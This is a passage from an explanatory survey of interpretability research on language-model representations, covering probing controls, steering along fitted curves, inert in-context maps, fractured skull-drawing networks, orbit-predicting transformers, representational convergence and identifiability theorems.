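The large hidden layer adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on real parts of speech and 21.6 on random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have done better on accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it.

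Control tasks can also mislead, because a high score on random labels can reflect the representation as well as the probe. Each random label depends on the word's identity, which the representation contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The count includes the effort of learning the probe, so a property that is easy to read from the representations needs few bits.

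A control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict from an internal state whether an intervention using that state would succeed. Success was more common for states early in the model's chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. For the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

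*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small networks that tracked parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. The probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes stayed at 50%. Parity was clearly present in the networks, but even a perfect probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe detects.

### Changing the representation

To test whether a model uses a direction v, researchers replace its internal vector h with h + αv partway through the computation and let the remaining layers finish. The factor α sets the size of the change. If v is a direction for grammatical number and the model switches from "are" to "is", the later layers depend on that direction. Several of the experiments on grammatical number used this method.

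A null result is harder to interpret. Suppose a network represents plural as (1, 1) and singular as (−1, −1), and chooses the verb form by the sign of the sum. Setting the first value to zero leaves the sum positive for plurals and negative for singulars, so the network still chooses the right verb form. But a probe that reads only the first value now fails, so the network seems to have lost the property without needing it. A new probe would find the property in the second value. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs a property.

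Another problem is that large changes can produce vectors that the model never computes on its own. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged its internal vectors for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the vector from one day to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and compared the two paths.

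On a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the middle of the straight line between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre and not close to any day. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of the tasks, unrelated words together became more probable near the midpoint than any single answer of the right kind.

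The researchers also added up how much the outputs differed from the model's outputs without intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the total was on average 2.8 times as large along the line. They then reversed the experiment by searching for internal vectors that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The paths they found followed the curve better than a straight line did, though only moderately well for ages (R² of 0.47 against 0.24).

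This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the arrangement as a whole, but weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer. The vectors came from layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has probably done most of the calculation, so the last layers could read the answer from a circle that played no part in calculating it. That would fit the finding that the same model adds months with ordinary base-10 arithmetic. The method also requires researchers to know the order of the concepts in advance, and in every task the answers were the concepts themselves. Nobody knows yet whether refusal or flattery has a curve that the method could follow.

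### Representations that a model hardly uses

A model may use a representation for one task and not for another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if a probe could read it but it does not affect the model's response.

Researchers placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on an invisible grid or line. For the grids, they gave language models a long random walk in which each word was a neighbor of the previous one on the grid. Ordinary English doesn't arrange these words this way, but as the walk went on, the models' vectors for the words came to reflect the grid, as earlier work had found. The tests used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

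The model reliably chose a neighbouring word when it had to continue the walk immediately, but it often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before its answer. The vectors reflected the grid equally well in both cases, so poor representations can't explain the difference.

In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "replace each word with the one two steps below it". The models did poorly, scoring about 40% at best on the small grid. On that grid, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score about 33% for one-step rules. Some of these models scored more than 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so their main difficulty wasn't learning the rule. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

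Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, solved some of the tasks that placed words on a line but nearly always failed those that used a grid. Newer models may do better. The evidence that the models don't use the grid in their representations is also indirect, because Lepori and colleagues compared representations with answers and did not intervene on the vectors.

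Wurgaft and colleagues did intervene in a task of this kind, by moving a model's representation along a surface fitted to the vectors of a 5 × 5 grid. This shifted the model's predictions horizontally or vertically, with little effect on the other coordinate. But they only asked the model to continue the walk. Together the two studies suggest that a model can use a map to continue a walk without being able to use it for a new purpose.

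### Prominent features and important ones

Analyses of a representation usually start with its strongest patterns, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several properties of each input. The properties were equally important to the task and the networks learned them equally well, but properties that were simpler to compute or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the representation.

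Suppose a simple property moves the representation by ±3 along one axis and a complex property moves it by ±1 along another. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the simple property accounts for 90% of the variation. The output layer can still recover both perfectly by giving the smaller one a larger weight. A researcher who plots only the first axis and treats the second as noise would miss the complex property, which is half of what the network computes.

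In *Representation Biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues discuss what this means for interpreting models and brains. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation depends entirely on the numbers, but someone without the key could not detect them in the patterns it produces.

The gender and topic directions in language models could be prominent for the same reason. They are strong modes of the text and the model learns them early, so their size alone doesn't show that the model relies on them heavily.

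### Two networks that draw the same skull

A model can also represent and use a property in a disorganised way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to produce fractured entangled representations. These are fractured because the network handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it.

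The main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Visitors had no fixed target, and one line of pictures eventually led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the bred network that draws the skull, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two networks produce skulls that look identical. Because each network's only input is a position, the researchers could draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show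 irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The next test was to change one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes an eye wink, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

A simpler case shows how networks that draw identical pictures can respond so differently to a change in their weights. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetric face. One sets the brightness at horizontal position x, measured from the center, with a single function g(|x|), and the other uses a separate function for each half. Changing a weight in g affects both eyes equally, but changing a weight in the left-hand function affects only the left eye.

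The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the main patterns across neurons and changed weights in random combinations. These tests could have revealed orderly features in combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron view would miss. The disorder also appeared for two other pictures and in networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity. The researchers illustrated only a selection of the weight changes but published the full set.

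### What the skull leaves open

Training a network to draw one skull doesn't reward it for being able to draw others. Symmetry would help if it had to draw thousands of skulls, and Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two, eight or trillions of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Networks that earlier researchers evolved towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than the ones visitors had bred. The fixed target, or the order in which the network acquires its features, may matter more than the training method.

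For large models the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but could not add the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. A model with separate procedures for different contexts would be expected to fail in this way, but the failures could have other causes, such as a lack of training pictures of ape hands. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly, which could mean either that it had one procedure for adding or that it had a larger number of separate ones.

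Researchers who examined a network trained on moves in the board game Othello found that it represented the state of the board. It computed this useful structure with many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

The replies differ on how serious the problem is. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that it is built into training on predictions, because models can agree on every observation and still respond differently when someone changes their parts. The argument is theoretical, without experiments. By contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers tend to represent independent parts of the world in perpendicular subspaces, even where a representation that did not fully separate them would be more accurate.

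Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to fix the problem while still using gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and added a term to the main network's loss that rewarded it for activity that was easy to reconstruct. With this term, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular internals.

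They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where answers wrap round like hours on a clock. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. The typical network trained with weight decay alone needed about 12 times as many steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems as one that also had the extra term. This count excludes the work of training the second network. Still, the experiment shows that gradient descent can reach more orderly solutions, at least in very small networks. Earlier work had found that regular internal patterns develop gradually in such transformers without the extra term, which suggests that ordinary training can sometimes make a network more orderly.

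### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested consistency without looking inside the model. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point.

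Newton's law of gravitation makes the force between two bodies proportional to each mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A model that had learned the law should need few examples to predict forces. This model predicted them poorly. The formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

The general method asks how a model extends a few examples to new cases. For a game such as Othello, the researchers assign "yes" or "no" at random to each state of the board, train the model on a few examples, and measure two things:

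R = the probability of equal predictions for two move sequences that lead to the same board

D = the probability of different predictions for two sequences that lead to different boards

A model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0, so both numbers are needed. The Othello models tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. This is close to what the theory of next-word prediction suggests, since contexts with the same possible continuations get similar vectors. The training task does little to make a model separate two boards until a difference between them affects a later move.

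The same reasoning applies to the planets. In these simulations each planet moves independently around its sun, so its path is an ellipse, and a model can extend an ellipse without calculating a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the law failed to emerge and argues that a transformer's built-in biases guide which kind of world model it learns. The result of Vafa and colleagues therefore shows that accurate prediction is not enough evidence that a model has found the underlying law, but not that prediction can never lead to it.

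### Whether models converge

If separately trained models arrange things the same way, the shared structure probably comes from the world or the data, not from the accidents of one training run. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, they are converging on a common representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images.

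Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the image model's representation and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's representation. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models tended to match image models more closely, but the highest scores were only around 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. That is still far above the 0.01 expected by chance for lists of ten among about a thousand items. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

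Their explanation extends the PMI result for word2vec from words to events in the world. If pictures and sentences were both complete records of the same events, they would have the same PMI values and the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the argument supports only partial convergence.

Some later evidence suggests that different models arrange text in similar ways. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated text vectors from one model's space to another's without learning from pairs of vectors for the same text. This would be very difficult if the two spaces had little in common, though all the models had learned from text.

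Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) are more critical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that common similarity measures give higher scores for wider and deeper models, even when the models have nothing in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the models still placed the same items close together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the agreement between text and image models also fell sharply when the comparison included millions of items instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, but in a large one the models match only if they place the same dog nearest, which they mostly don't.

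The bias towards simple features can inflate agreement too. Suppose two networks share the simple property from the earlier example, with a variance of 9, but their complex properties, with a variance of 1, are unrelated. A common measure of similarity, which compares the dot products between all pairs of items, then gives

9² / (9² + 1²) = 0.99

The two networks look almost identical, although half of what they compute is different.

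### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model's behaviour determines its representation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) proves one for the last layer of a language model. The proof starts from the earlier formula, in which the log ratio of two words' probabilities is h · (u_w − u_v), the dot product of the context vector and the offset between the words' output vectors.

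If h has d numbers, choose d pairs of words whose offsets point in independent directions, and make these offsets the rows of a table L. The product Lh is then a list of d log ratios. A second model that gives exactly the same probabilities in every context has its own table L′ and vector h′, but the list must be the same:

L′h′ = Lh, so h′ = (L′)⁻¹ L h

If L′ is also invertible, one fixed linear transformation therefore turns every context vector of the first model into the second model's vector for the same context. Linear probes can then read the same properties in both models. Equal offsets also stay equal, so a concept direction that is perfectly constant in one model is constant in the other.

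Distances and angles have no such guarantee. Suppose one model represents two contexts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. A second model could represent them as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the second number in each of its output vectors is ten times as large as in the first model, all the predictions stay the same. Predictions alone therefore don't determine which contexts are similar, or how parallel two unequal offsets are. If these match across real models, the cause must be something else, such as gradient descent or weight decay.

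The theorem also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, but those of real models are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that models can be very close by the usual measure and still have very different representations. One reason is that rare words hardly affect that measure. Lowering a word's probability from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the measure but changes the log ratio by 6.9.

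The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, so it doesn't conflict with the example of the two skull networks, which differ in their hidden layers. And it doesn't show that either model's directions correspond to the real causes of the data. For example, two models could agree perfectly on the orbits of planets without either one representing force.

### Whether this amounts to understanding

The dispute about understanding is partly about what meaning is. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends. A system trained only on text has no access to that relation, so in their view it can't learn meaning, however well its vectors are arranged. The map of cities inside a language model would then reflect how people write about cities, but nothing would connect it to the cities themselves.

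In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone can understand "king" largely through its connections with "queen", "throne" and "kingdom", without having met a king. On this account, the arrangement of a model's internal states is direct evidence about meaning, and the training objective is not evidence either way. More experiments on vectors won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides would interpret the same results differently.

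Other critics accept that internal structure could amount to understanding but doubt that models have the right kind. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull network an impostor because it produces the right picture without representing the symmetry a person sees in it. Lepori and colleagues point out that a world model is supposed to support new uses, which an inert representation doesn't. The orbit experiments raise the same doubt about models that predict well.

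A defender can answer that this standard is very strict. People also do arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts, and they often fail to apply what they know in an unfamiliar setting. A model that uses many overlapping rules can still have general ability, since it may answer correctly in every case that matters.

Researchers can test the facts behind this dispute, unlike the one about meaning, and the answer can differ between relations within one model. Language models represent grammatical number, use it to choose verbs, and apply it in sentences with several distracting nouns. The evidence that they understand number, in this limited sense, is much stronger than the evidence that a model understands the grid of words, which it maps but can't use.
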